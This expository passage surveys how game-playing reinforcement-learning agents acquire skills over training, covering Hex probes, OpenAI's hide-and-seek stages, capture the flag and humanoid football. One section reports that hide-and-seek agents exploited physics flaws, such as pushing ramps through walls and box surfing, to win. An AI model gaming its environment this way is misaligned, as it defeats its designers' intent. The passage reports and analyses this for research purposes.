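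The percentages appear to be based on checkpoints, which Jones spaced exponentially, so that each took a fixed multiple of the computation used for the one before. If that multiple were 1.5, the twelfth of 20 checkpoints would come after 4% of the total computation. "60% of the way through training" may therefore be very early in terms of games played, although the spacing cannot reverse the order of two events.

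### How the network learns from its search

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which for this agent is

$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\pi\cdot\log p+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here *v* is the network's value, *z* the result of the game, *p* the policy prior and π the move probabilities that the search produces. The second term is smallest when *p* and π are equal, and the last term keeps the weights θ small.

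Suppose the network gives the winning reply in a bridge test a probability of only 2%. When the search tries that reply, the chain is complete, so the search receives the game's true result regardless of the network's evaluation. It may then give the move a probability of 90%. The move contributes 0.9 × log 50, or about 3.5, to the loss, compared with only 0.09 if the network also gave it 90%. Training therefore raises the move's prior in this position and in others that the network represents similarly. The next search will try the move sooner and can use more of its 64 positions to examine what comes before or after it. With so few positions, an untrained agent's search might try the winning reply once or not at all, which could explain why even the search failed most tests at first.

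Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, had already demonstrated this loop in 9 × 9 Hex. They trained a network to imitate a tree search that used 10,000 simulations per move. The network alone then played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When they used the network to guide the search, the guided search won 97% of games against the original, whereas doubling the original's simulations won only 56%. Later in training, networks without search comfortably outperformed earlier networks with it. The network therefore lags behind its search at the same point in training, but soon reaches the level its search had earlier.

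Anthony and colleagues found little variation across five training runs, but all five started from the same pre-trained network. They also measured only playing strength, so their results don't show whether the network learns every concept from search at the same rate.

The network could in principle have recognised a bridge as valuable before the search could use one, because its value estimate is also trained on game results. Lovering and colleagues point out this possibility but are not surprised that the search came first. In a forced bridge test, the winning reply ends the game immediately, which is about the easiest case for a search.

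### Is a concept readable before the agent uses it?

Lovering and colleagues found that Hex agents generally began to use a concept, as measured by behavioural tests, before probe accuracy for it began to rise. They dated the start of learning on each measure to the first checkpoint with a 5% improvement over the baseline. Both measures levelled off near the end of training. The exceptions were the ladder escape and the bottleneck, which probes could detect easily. These patterns always lie along the edges, so they have fewer possible positions, and the shuffled control did well on them too.

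The difficulty of improving by 5% differs between the two measures. A behavioural score can rise from almost nothing to 100%, while the charts of probe accuracy begin at 60%, and guessing gets half of the boards right. More importantly, Lovering and colleagues attribute the early behavioural gains to the search. Their result is good evidence that the complete agent used concepts before a probe could read them from the network. To show that the network itself did so, they would have to compare the probe results with the policy's results without search.

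Whether an agent uses a concept before or after it becomes readable in its network can depend on how hard the test of use is. In Hex, the test is completing a chain, which takes only one move. Chess seemed to show the opposite order, since material counted in AlphaZero's evaluation before the program could handle exchanges well, but judging a complicated exchange takes much more than knowing what pieces are worth.

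### Four networks of different sizes

Lovering and colleagues repeated the main tests on three other agents.

| Layers | Units per layer | Checkpoints | Games won against MoHex, playing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | 20 | 92% |
| 8 | 256 | 19 | 77% |
| 4 | 512 | 20 | 92% |
| 2 | 1,024 | 20 | 92% |

By the end of training, probes detect long-term concepts best in the network's middle layers and short-term concepts best in its last layers. The researchers suggest this is because short-term concepts need information from the whole board, since a chain has to reach both sides, or because they directly affect the next move and so belong near the output.

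The order in which the agents learned the nine concepts offers less to compare, because even the main agent did not learn them in a clear sequence. Lovering and colleagues conclude that concepts of differing complexity develop in parallel. They plot onsets for all four agents but give no ranking or rank correlation. With about 20 checkpoints, many concepts are likely to have the same onset checkpoint. If the onsets of all nine fell within three checkpoints, at least nine of the 36 pairs of concepts would be tied.

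The lack of a sequence is interesting because the larger templates contain bridges, so the bridge might be expected to come clearly first. A player who answers a move in the middle of a span by forming two bridges must be able to defend them afterwards. The tests may hide a difference in when the templates were learned, since in all of them the agent can win by stopping a chain that the opponent is about to complete. An agent that learned this skill would improve on every template at once. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that scores on the different templates were similar, though not identical.

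The paper reports only one training run for each agent size. The three seeds in its tables apply to the probes and test boards, so the error bars don't measure how much the order would vary between training runs of the same network. Any difference between two agents could come from their sizes or from chance.

### Changing what the search teaches

Lovering and colleagues did not test the effect of altering the network's activations or its search. They also did not check whether the agent fails a test on the same boards where a probe fails to detect the concept. The timing and the training method are consistent with search discovering a concept and the network then learning it, but other explanations could fit too. The test boards are also artificial, with random stones that might never occur together in self-play, so the agent may have used bridges in its own games before it passed these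 tests.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, intervened in this way in 19 × 19 Go and in 9 × 9 Gomoku, where the aim is to get five stones in a row. They added hand-written tactical rules that steered the search towards urgent moves, such as blocking four in a row. The network never received the rules as input, so it could learn from them only through the moves and games that the search produced. After 40 rounds of training, they switched the rules off and counted how often the agent made a necessary defensive move.

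| Rules during training | Rules during the test | Gomoku | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| On | Off | 26.3% | 33.8% |
| On | On | 100% | 99.6% |

The agents that had trained with the rules defended better with the rules off, which is direct evidence that a network can learn a behaviour from its search, although they had learned only part of it. The tests with the rules off still used an ordinary search of 32 simulations, so they do not measure the network alone. The probability that the network itself assigned to tactical moves rose from 0.3% to 24% in Go, but only from 2.5% to 3.4% in Gomoku.

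Li and colleagues also tested defensive patterns that differed in structure from those in training. Training with the rules improved defence by 17.3 percentage points on familiar kinds of pattern but by only 1.3 points on the new ones. The Hex tests moved each template around the board but kept its shape, so they would not have revealed such a limit.

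## Hide-and-seek: six stages of tool use

In chess, Go and Hex, both players have much the same moves and the same aim. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI instead used hide-and-seek, in which hiders try to stay out of sight and seekers try to find them. A new skill on one side can make the other side's habits useless, so if opponents can determine the order in which agents learn, the effect should be easy to see here. The agents also play without tree search; a network picks each action directly from what the agent observes. Any skill they show therefore comes from the network, whereas in Hex it was not always clear whether a skill came from the network or the search.

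### The game and its reward

The game runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Agents can move around a flat arena, turn, grab objects in front of them and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The arena contains fixed walls and movable boxes and ramps, and the layout changes from game to game. An agent receives the positions and speeds of objects and other agents as numbers, but only for those in front of it and in its line of sight.

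At each time step, every hider scores 1 if the whole team is hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers score the opposite. A game, or episode, lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase in which the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. Agents also lose points for straying too far from the play area, but they get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

One skill can therefore reverse the result. If the hiders seal themselves in before the preparation phase ends and stay hidden, each scores 144. If a seeker gets over the wall 50 steps after that phase ends and keeps them in view, each hider scores 50 − 94, or −44.

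All agents normally share one set of network weights, but each acts on its own observations and memory. They learn by proximal policy optimization, a standard method that makes actions more likely if they turn out better than a value function predicted, and limits how much the policy changes at each update. According to OpenAI's own account of the work, the value function can also use information about out-of-sight objects and agents during training.

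### From running to box surfing

Baker and colleagues distinguish six stages. The episode counts below are approximate running totals.

| Stage | Starts at | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | The beginning | Hiders flee and seekers pursue them |
| Fort building | 25 million episodes | Hiders shut themselves in with boxes and lock them |
| Ramp use | 100 million | Seekers push a ramp to the fort and climb over the wall |
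| Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders move the ramps away and lock them during preparation |
| Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort |
| Surf defence | Some time after box surfing | Hiders lock the boxes as well |

Once the seekers chase well, running away works badly, so the hiders have a reason to build a fort. A closed fort keeps out seekers that can only run, which gives them a reason to climb. Seekers that can climb use ramps to get over the walls, so the hiders start to lock the ramps far from their fort.

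Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end there. But a seeker can still use a locked ramp by dragging a box to it, walking up the ramp and stepping onto the box. The simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they are off the ground, so a seeker that grabs the box beneath it and pushes will move with the box. It can ride the box to the fort and drop in. The hiders respond by locking every box before they build.

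The hiders needed only about 10 million episodes to counter the seekers' use of ramps. The seekers needed 75 million to find a way into the forts and another 270 million to get around the locked ramps. One likely reason is that the hiders had already been moving and locking boxes for 75 million episodes and only had to do the same with a ramp. A seeker learning to climb has to bring a ramp to the right wall, go up it and drop inside before its score improves, and surfing takes even more steps.

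### How the researchers dated the stages

Baker and colleagues worked out when each stage occurred by tracking the movement and locking of objects separately in the preparation phase and the main phase of the game. When hiders start building forts, they move boxes further during preparation and have more of them locked by the end of it. Ramp use should show up as ramps moving after the seekers are released, and ramp defence as ramps locked before then. When seekers surf on boxes, the boxes move during the main phase, and when hiders defend against surfing, they lock more boxes during preparation.

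No one can identify a strategy from these measures without watching the games. OpenAI points out that the distance an object has moved does not indicate its direction.

The episode totals for each stage are also approximate. In separate experiments on scale, Baker and colleagues report that their default network reached ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours of training, but adding up the gaps between stages gives 110 million. The two figures may come from different runs or from different standards for when ramp defence had started. The difference of about 22 million episodes is small compared with the 270 million before the next stage, but it is more than twice the 10 million between ramp use and ramp defence.

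### Autocurricula

Baker and colleagues took the term autocurriculum from *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), which illustrates it with Go. If one player alone on the board tries to surround as much territory as possible, the best plan is to place a ring of stones along the edge, and after finding it the player has nothing left to learn. When an opponent also places stones, every improvement by one player creates a new problem for the other.

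Leibo and colleagues call such a problem a challenge, by which they mean a change in how much one policy is worth compared with others. In hide-and-seek, a seeker's gain from using ramps can be written as

$$\Delta(h)=V(\text{ramp}\mid h)-V(\text{chase}\mid h)$$

where *V* is the seeker's expected score and *h* is what the hiders do. If the hiders run around in the open, fetching a ramp wastes time and Δ is negative. Once they sit in a closed fort, chasing achieves nothing and Δ becomes positive, although the rules and the seekers' abilities are the same as before.

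Reinforcement learning agents usually have to balance exploiting what already works against exploring alternatives. Leibo and colleagues argue that agents in an autocurriculum explore without aiming to, because pursuing reward leads them to new behavior as the other players change. They call this exploration by exploitation.

Leibo and colleagues also distinguish choosing a strategy from learning to carry it out with basic actions such as moving and grabbing. This distinction helps explain the uneven gaps between the stages. The hiders' forts made climbing worth learning at about 25 million episodes, but the seekers still had to discover how. In hide-and-seek, the agents' opponents seem to determine which skill is useful next, and how hard it is to carry out seems to determine how long the agents take to discover it.

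An autocurriculum does not necessarily produce progress. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, agents may repeat the same few challenges forever, and an old strategy can return when an agent forgets how to beat it. Such cycles are well documented in StarCraft II. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, the hiders' later defences add to the earlier ones. For example, hiders can lock the ramps as well as the boxes if they have time for both.

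OpenAI compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents that had no opponents and earned reward for reaching situations they had rarely visited. The agents without opponents moved objects with no clear purpose, and their interactions with objects became less meaningful as the description of the situation became more detailed. Competition evidently directed the hide-and-seek agents towards forts and ramps. But the comparison removed the opponents and also changed the reward, so it does not isolate the effect of opponents that keep improving. A more direct test would be to stop training the seekers before they learn to climb and check whether the hiders ever start locking ramps.

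### What agreement between seeds can show

Baker and colleagues plot three seeds, and all three follow the same sequence. This agreement is weak evidence about the learner, because each skill is useful only after another has appeared. Hiders gain nothing by locking the ramps until seekers use them, or by locking spare boxes until seekers surf on them.

Seekers are likely to learn ramp use before box surfing, even though either can get them into a fort. Surfing begins with a climb up a ramp, so a seeker practising it would almost certainly discover that it could push the ramp to the fort instead. It would have little reason to surf while that worked.

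Each later strategy becomes useful only after an earlier one has appeared, but agents can also learn behaviour before it is useful. Hiders could learn to lock every object within reach, since an unnecessary lock does little harm beyond the time it takes. They would then be defended against ramps and surfing before the seekers had tried either. The seekers might never find a way in, and the sequence would stop at fort building. The later stages were therefore possible partly because the hiders did not generalise from locking boxes to locking ramps.

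How many stages a run reaches is more informative than their order, because nothing forces training to continue to the end.

| Condition | Stages reached |
|---|---|
| Standard game, three seeds | Six |
| A separate policy for each agent | Six |
| Less variation between games | Four |
| Still less variation | Two |
| Batches of 8,000 or 16,000 | Never reached the fourth in the episodes allowed |
| Value function without the hidden information | No more than three |

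A network shared by all the agents learns both to hide and to seek, so what it learns about ramps as a seeker could help it as a hider. Giving each agent its own policy tests whether the stages depend on this sharing. Agents with separate policies still went through all six stages, though they needed more episodes, so the seekers' discoveries can affect the hiders through play alone.

Agents went through more stages when the games varied more. In the standard game, walls and objects are arranged differently every time. When Baker and colleagues made the games more alike, the sequence ended after four stages, and when they reduced the variation further, it ended after two. Tesauro thought that dice helped TD-Gammon in a similar way. A random layout sometimes puts a ramp next to a wall at the right moment. It also makes memorised routines less useful, because a fort that depends on a box being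 in a particular corner will fail in the next game. The results don't show which of these effects mattered more.

The batch is the amount of experience used in each update of the network. Baker and colleagues count it in chunks of 10 time steps, so a batch of 32,000 contains 320,000 steps. OpenAI reports that batches of 32,000 or more all reached ramp defence after roughly similar numbers of episodes, and that larger ones took much less time. It also reports that runs with smaller batches did not reach ramp defence in the episodes allotted. Those batches may have contained too few successful climbs for the update to distinguish from noise, or the runs might simply have needed more episodes.

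The value function matters for a similar reason. If its input omits a seeker on the far side of a wall, it cannot reliably predict whether the hiders are safe or about to lose, and its wrong estimates lead training to reward or discourage the wrong actions. When the hidden information was removed from its input, the agents got no further than ramp use. This limit came from the learner, since neither the game nor the agents' own observations had changed.

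### Shortcuts through the physics

The six stages did not appear in every version of the game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their developers, describes early versions in which the floor had no edge. The hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The seekers could not counter this, so the hiders always won and there was no pressure towards a next stage. The longer sequence appeared only after Baker and colleagues enclosed the arena and added the penalty for leaving it.

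In the enclosed arena, hiders found another flaw in the simulator. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it passed through the wall and out of the game. This is a stronger defence than locking the ramp, because seekers can still climb a locked ramp. Box surfing starts from a ramp, so if the hiders had removed every ramp in every game, the seekers could not have learned to surf, and the sequence would have ended with ramp defence.

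Surfing also depends on a quirk of the simulator. Dharna and colleagues note that the designers wanted the agents to find strategies that people might try, without exploiting flaws in the physics. The designers removed the endless running because it prevented further development, but box surfing became one of the six published stages. The number of stages therefore depends on both what the agents could learn and which flaws the researchers chose to fix.

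### Other rooms and other rewards

Baker and colleagues also tried a simpler layout called the quadrant, which has a room in one corner of the arena. Hiders can make a fort by blocking the doorway. The first four stages were the same as in the standard game, as they were in a version with a reward for food.

In a third variant, the hiders had food to protect, and they trapped the seekers instead of shutting themselves in. This fits the objective, since a trapped seeker can't reach the food. Boxes and ramps alone evidently do not produce the usual sequence of strategies. Seekers start using ramps to reach the hiders only if the reward first makes it worthwhile for hiders to wall themselves in.

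*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu et al., 2023) uses the quadrant to test a faster way of training, with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. The sequence ends with ramp defence, at what the paper describes as a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. It probably stops there because there are so few objects. If the only box is blocking the door, the seeker has nothing to surf on.

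Chen and colleagues first show in a simple game why agents can take so long to learn a chain of actions. One player wins only by beating the other at rock-paper-scissors *n* times in a row, and a single draw or loss ends the game with no reward. If both choose at random, the chance of winning is

$$P=\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^n$$

The chance is 1 in 243 with five rounds and 1 in 59,049 with ten, so an agent that always starts from the first round hardly ever gets the reward. If it practises the last round first, then the last two, and so on, the experience it needs grows only in proportion to the number of rounds.

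Their method applies this idea to larger games by storing situations the agents have already met and starting some new games from them. It favours situations with a high weight:

$$w(s)=\alpha\left(\operatorname{mean}_i\left[V_i^{\text{new}}(s)-V_i^{\text{old}}(s)\right]\right)^2+\operatorname{Var}_i\left[V_i(s)\right]$$

*Vᵢ* is one side's estimate of how situation *s* will turn out. Both sides' estimates are expressed from the same side's point of view. The first term is large when the estimates are changing quickly, and the second is large when the two sides' estimates differ. The constant α balances the two terms. The regret-guided method in Go also restarted games from situations where the program had more to learn.

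While the hiders were learning to build forts, the method often started them inside the room, close to where they needed to be. During the ramp-use stage, it often started the seeker near a wall. Training went through the same four stages in the same order as ordinary self-play but needed half as much experience. Making useful actions easier to discover therefore changed only the timing, as one would expect if the opponents determine the order. This is weak evidence, though, because the four stages could hardly have come in a different order.

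### Testing the skills outside the game

Baker and colleagues devised five tests of whether agents that build forts in hide-and-seek have learned something general about objects or only a routine for this game. In one, an agent fixed in place watches objects disappear to the left or right and has to predict how many went each way. In another, it has to find a box, lock it and return to where it started. The other three tests are locking several boxes in the right order, moving boxes to marked places, and building a shelter around an object.

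The researchers continued training the hide-and-seek agents on these tasks and compared them with agents that started from random weights and agents that had trained by seeking out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning, locking in order, and placing boxes. They did slightly worse than the exploring agents at counting. At building a shelter, the task closest to what they did in the game, they reached the same final score but learned more slowly.

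OpenAI calls these results mixed and suggests that the skills had become too entangled to adapt easily. The agents moved boxes precisely in every game, but a small amount of further training wasn't enough for them to apply the skill elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues also ran the tests on policies from each of the six stages. They found that policies from early in training had an ability to count that later policies had lost. This may be because an agent that is running and chasing has to keep track of others as they pass out of view, while a hider in a finished fort has less to follow, but the test can't confirm this explanation.

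This loss matters when describing the order of learning because the six stages list only what was new in the agents' play, which makes skills seem to accumulate steadily. Counting was never one of the stages, and someone watching the games would not have seen the agents gain or lose it. ELF OpenGo also relapsed on ladders, but ladders are part of Go, so the researchers had a reason to keep testing them.

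### Later versions of the game

Repeating large-scale hide-and-seek takes a lot of computing power. In *SRL*, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) built a system that spreads reinforcement learning over thousands of processors, and tested it on hide-and-seek with the original environment, network and training settings. They also tried to run the experiment on other openly available systems, but none could handle batches of 320,000 steps.

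Mei and colleagues' agents went through the first four stages and reached ramp defence up to five times as fast as OpenAI's had. The factor of five is approximate, because Mei and colleagues could compare only with published times and OpenAI had not said what hardware it used. Their fastest set-up also needed less experience to reach ramp defence, which they suggest is because network delays and out-of-date data interfered less with learning. Even with the same game and settings, the number of episodes needed to reach a stage, such as 110 million, depends partly on the computers used.

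In an arena twice the size, with games of the same length and the same computing resources, the agents took almost twice as long to learn to lock the ramps. The hiders had to search further for boxes and ramps and had no extra time to prepare.

These experiments and Chen and colleagues' work on the quadrant are good evidence that the first four stages can be reproduced. They are not fully independent, because Yi Wu co-wrote both papers and the original study. Neither paper reports box surfing or the defence against it, so the evidence for the last two stages still comes mainly from OpenAI's runs.

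*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) departs much further from the original. It introduces agents that fly like drones, so a seeker might not need a ramp, and it uses a different learning algorithm for each team. It also examines whether a planned series of lessons helps hiders use tools, and whether rewards for specific goals bring strategies out sooner. Both are reasonable ways to speed up training, but they would make the result less useful for studying an autocurriculum. If researchers reward the agents for using a tool, the opponents are no longer the only reason to learn it.

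*AgentGarten* (2026), the most recent version, places a pretrained AI model in a game with one hider and one seeker, who take turns. Each sees the scene as generated video from its own viewpoint and acts by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, each player reviews what happened and adds notes to a playbook that agents in later rounds can consult.

Hiders were building shelters with panels by the fourth round, after at most 20 games, and seekers were crossing walls with a ramp by the tenth, after at most 50. Baker and colleagues' agents took about 25 million and 100 million games, respectively. *AgentGarten* warns against using these counts to compare efficiency, because the older agents started from random weights and had to learn how objects move, while a pretrained model starts with knowledge of what a ramp is for and mainly has to learn how to use one through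 its controls. In one game, a seeker jumped from the ramp and fell short, then moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

The order is the same as in 2019, although the learner is very different. That fits the view that the game and the opponents determine the order. However, the evidence comes from one recorded run and covers only two stages, and ramps are again useful mainly after the hider has blocked the way in. The model's training data may also have included accounts of OpenAI's experiment, which was well known by the time the model was trained.

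## Capture the flag: behaviour and game knowledge in 3D team agents

Capture the flag restricts the order of learning less than hide-and-seek, where most new skills were useless until the other team had learned something first. A player can attack, defend or follow a teammate from the first minute, so agents could learn these habits in many different orders. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) tracked what agents did, and what their networks represented, over 450,000 games.

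### The game

The agents play a modified version of Quake III Arena, a first-person video game from 1999, in teams of two. Each team has a flag in its base. To score, a player has to touch the other team's flag, carry it home and touch their own flag, which must be in its place. Players can also tag opponents, who then return to their own base after a delay. A tagged carrier drops the flag, which a teammate can pick up or an opponent can return to its base by touching it. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

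Maps are either mazes of rooms and corridors or hilly landscapes with rocks and cacti, and the layout changes from game to game. Fifteen times a second, an agent receives a small image of its view and picks one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. Teammates can communicate only through their actions in the game. Each agent's 450,000 games, at five minutes each, amount to more than four years of continuous play.

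### Two levels of training

Jaderberg and colleagues found that agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. A game consists of 4,500 decisions, and only the final score shows who won. Their training method multiplies a reward by 0.99 for every step of delay, so a reward for winning is worth almost nothing at the start of the game.

The game also awards points for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or losing a flag to the other team. Each agent has its own table of weights that turns these events into an internal reward. If ρ with subscript *t* is the event at step *t* and *w* is the agent's table, reinforcement learning maximises

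$$J_{\text{inner}}=E\left[\sum_{t}0.99^{\,t}\,w(\rho_t)\right]$$

A second, slower process, population-based training, adjusts the reward weights to maximise the probability that the agent's team wins. Many agents train at once, and altered copies of strong agents replace weak ones. Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents together and usually put agents of similar strength in the same game. Periodically, the procedure picked two agents and estimated from their ratings how often a team of two copies of one would beat two copies of the other. If one agent was sufficiently weaker, it copied the other's network, reward weights and training settings. Each copied reward weight then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%, and the agent played at least 1,000 games before it could be changed again.

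The procedure copied a stronger agent over a weaker one once the stronger agent's chance of winning reached 70%. That corresponds to a gap of only about 74 rating points between the two agents, because the method adds up the ratings of a team's members.

### Camping, following and defending

Jaderberg and colleagues divide training into three phases. Early on, agents camp in the opponents' base and wait for the flag to reappear. Midway through, they often follow a teammate who is carrying the flag, but later they mostly stop. Towards the end, they spend more time defending their own base. The researchers describe this as a resurgence of defence, so a low threshold for onset could date it much earlier.

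*Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's later account of the work, also charts when the agents overtook people. The human players were 40 volunteers with experience of first-person games, and "strong" means the best fifth of them.

| Games played | Development |
|---|---|
| 45,000 | Information that a teammate holds the flag is spread across the network |
| About 100,000 | Agents overtake average human players |
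| About 180,000 | Agents overtake strong human players |
| About 200,000 | A single unit carries the information about the teammate |
| 450,000 | Training ends |

The researchers found the behaviours by clustering clips of recorded games, rather than starting from a list of tactics. Each clip lasted two seconds and contained 30 steps, and each step was described by 56 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent was in its own base, whether it could see its teammate and who held each flag. The researchers then trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and tries to reconstruct the original from them. This reduced each clip from 1,680 values to 128. Finally, they fitted a mixture of 32 bell-shaped clusters to 400,000 compressed clips and assigned each clip to one cluster. Names such as "home base defence" describe what happens in a cluster's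 clips.

The method needs no labelled examples of camping or defending, but it still depends on the 56 facts and the number of clusters the researchers chose. A different number of clusters might have split a behaviour in two or merged it with another. The clips are also only two seconds long, so a clip of an agent behind a flag carrier could show an escort or two players who happen to be running home down the same corridor.

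The agents always played these recorded games against the same scripted opponents of medium skill. The shift from following to defending therefore reflects a change in the agents. In ordinary self-play, it could have been a temporary response to how the other agents were playing at the time.

Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that agents followed their teammates less as they learned to cooperate in a more complementary way. This is plausible, because two players in the same place can't also attack and defend. Jaderberg and colleagues don't report a test of this explanation. One could test it by forcing agents from the middle of training and from late in training to follow their teammates, and seeing whether each group wins less often.

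Camping depends on the design of the network. The full agent combines a fast network, which updates at every step, with a slow one that updates every 5 to 20 steps. Camping appeared only in agents with both. An agent without the slow network, trained on the same game in the same way, skips this part of the sequence, which is good evidence that the learner's design affects the sequence. The slow network also helped with teamwork. In a version of the game without opponents, pairs of full agents captured 37 flags per match, compared with 23 for pairs without the slow network.

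The researchers also compared the agents' behaviour with that of the human players. If *p* and *q* are the shares of time that two players spend in each of the 32 clusters, the Hellinger distance between them is

$$H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{32}\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

The measure is 0 for identical habits and 1 for habits with nothing in common. The agent's habits were closest to those of people at 200,000 games, soon after it had overtaken strong human players, and then became less similar. This is weak evidence for recapitulation, because the human data come from experienced players at one point in their lives. To compare the order of learning, researchers would have to record beginners as they improve.

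### What the network represents

Jaderberg and colleagues used linear probes to test what the network represented at several points in training. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each about five moments from the recent past to the near future, giving 200 features. They measured how often a probe gave a higher score to a situation where the answer was yes than to one where it was no. Guessing gives 50%. The probe for whether both flags were lying loose on the map reached 91% on the trained agent, compared with 70% on an agent trained by ordinary self-play with fixed rewards.

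Agents learned about their own base first, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. They learned about tagging and their teammate's situation later. An agent learns about its own base first because it starts every game there and returns whenever an opponent tags it, so it has seen thousands of images of that room before it finds the other one. It can't pick up the flag until it reaches the opponents' base. On indoor maps, each base also has its own colour, which makes the rooms easy to recognise.

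Agents can meet opponents and teammates from the first game, so the rules don't explain why they learned about tagging and teammates later. Jaderberg and colleagues describe the earlier flag knowledge as immediately useful, and an agent that can barely find its way to a flag probably gains little from tracking its teammate. The internal rewards also favoured the flag early on, so it is hard to tell whether agents learned about flags first because of the game or because of how the rewards were weighted.

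Some of this knowledge may be easier to acquire than it sounds, because a small on-screen display shows the status of the flags and an agent can learn part of it by reading that display. The researchers examined a unit that responds when an opponent holds the flag and found that the parts of the image that affected it changed over a few steps. It depended first on the opponent carrying the flag, then on both opponents, and, after the flag had gone back to base, on the display. The unit seems to combine the agent's view of the room with information from the display.

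The clearest change over time is in how the network represents that a teammate holds the flag. After 45,000 games, a tenth of the agent's training, a probe could read this from many units together. By about 200,000 games, one unit was enough. The date of onset is therefore more than four times as late if onset requires a single unit to carry the information, rather than just a probe being able to find it. The agent may have used the information well before a single unit carried it.

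A single unit counted only if a simple cut-off on its activity gave the right answer in more than 97% of steps over 100 games. This threshold is easier to meet for rare events. If a teammate held the flag only 2% of the time, a rule that always answered no would be right in 98% of steps. Jaderberg and colleagues also plot the unit's activity with and without the event, and the two are clearly distinct, so the unit probably didn't pass just because the event was rare. They don't report switching the unit off, so the agent may hardly use it.

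The agent's network can store information during a game and read it back later. The researchers mapped where the agent had been when it stored the memories it read most often, and these places changed considerably during training. By 450,000 games, it mostly recalled moments near its own base and just outside the opponents' base. This is useful on an unfamiliar map, where the agent has to find the entrances to both bases repeatedly. On its first trip through a new map, the trained agent recalled the path it had just taken. Later in the same game, in almost the same spot, it recalled entering the opponents' base.

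The resulting routes were regular enough for people to exploit. Two professional games testers studied the agents on one fixed map for six hours, mapped their usual paths, and then won consistently by avoiding those paths. On maps that changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time.

### How far the order can be trusted

Thirty agents sounds like a large sample, but they are not 30 repeats of the experiment. They play with and against one another, so a tactic that spreads through the population changes what every agent has to learn. They also copy whole networks. After a few rounds of copying, many agents may descend from the same ancestor and share its habits for that reason alone. A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If *n* agents have an average correlation of *r* with one another, their mean is only as reliable as the mean of

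$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustration, 30 agents are worth about two. Jaderberg and colleagues ran the training separately on indoor and outdoor maps, but they describe a single progression and do not compare the order in one population with the order in another.

Copying also complicates the history of any one agent, because a sudden change in its behaviour may come from learning or from receiving another agent's network. The progression therefore describes a line of descent more than an individual learner.

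The changing rewards are a more serious problem for explaining the order. Early in training, the agents get a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. This reward later shrinks, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opponents both double. Home defence becomes more common as the penalty grows, but the agents may have become better at defending or may simply have had more reason to defend. AlphaZero and the hide-and-seek agents do not have this problem because their objectives stayed the same throughout training.

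The change in rewards is still part of what the system learned, since population-based training, not a person, selected the weights that helped agents win. But the weights and the behaviour influence each other. A heavier penalty for captures by the opponents encourages defence, and once the agents can defend, that penalty may be more useful for winning. To separate these effects, researchers could train a new population with the final weights from the start and check whether defence still comes late. Jaderberg and colleagues did train a population with fixed rewards, but they used the game's standard points, which include no penalty for a capture by the opponents. They report how strong those agents became but not when their behaviour changed.

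The researchers also chose the boundaries between the three phases themselves, and they give no rule for where one phase should end. Knowledge, rewards, behaviour and memory all change gradually over the 450,000 games, and the phases are a convenient way to describe those changes. The more specific findings, such as the rise and fall of following, do not depend on where the boundaries are.

### Humanoid football

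A football experiment from the same company repeated its training with separate populations, but fixed much of the learning order in advance. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) trained teams of two humanoid players in a physics simulator. Each player has 56 joint movements to control and can't stand up before training.

Training had three stages. The players first learned to move by imitating 105 minutes of recorded human motion, which produced a fixed controller that turns a general intention into joint movements. They then practised four drills alone: following a target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking the ball to a target. Finally, they played matches, using population-based training with populations of 16. During matches, the training discouraged them from straying too far from the skills they learned in the drills.

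The researchers therefore set the order from movement to ball skills to matches. Within the match stage, Liu and colleagues found two further phases that they had not scheduled. For the first 1.5 billion steps, or about 24 hours, the players became faster, got better at standing up after a fall and kept the ball more. Teamwork declined at first because both players on a team chased the ball and crowded around it. After that, one player usually went for the ball while the other moved into space, and passes became longer and more frequent.

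To find out what a player was paying attention to, the researchers moved one object to a random place and measured how much the player's action probabilities changed:

$$\text{CPD}(b)=E\left[D_{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s_{b'})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_b)\right)\right]$$

Here *s* with subscript *b* is the original situation, *s* with subscript *b′* is the same situation with object *b* moved, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. They also set up short test games in which passing to a teammate on one wing should be a good idea.

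| Measure | Early in the match stage | After 80 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the ball compared with the teammate | 40 times | Less than 5 times |
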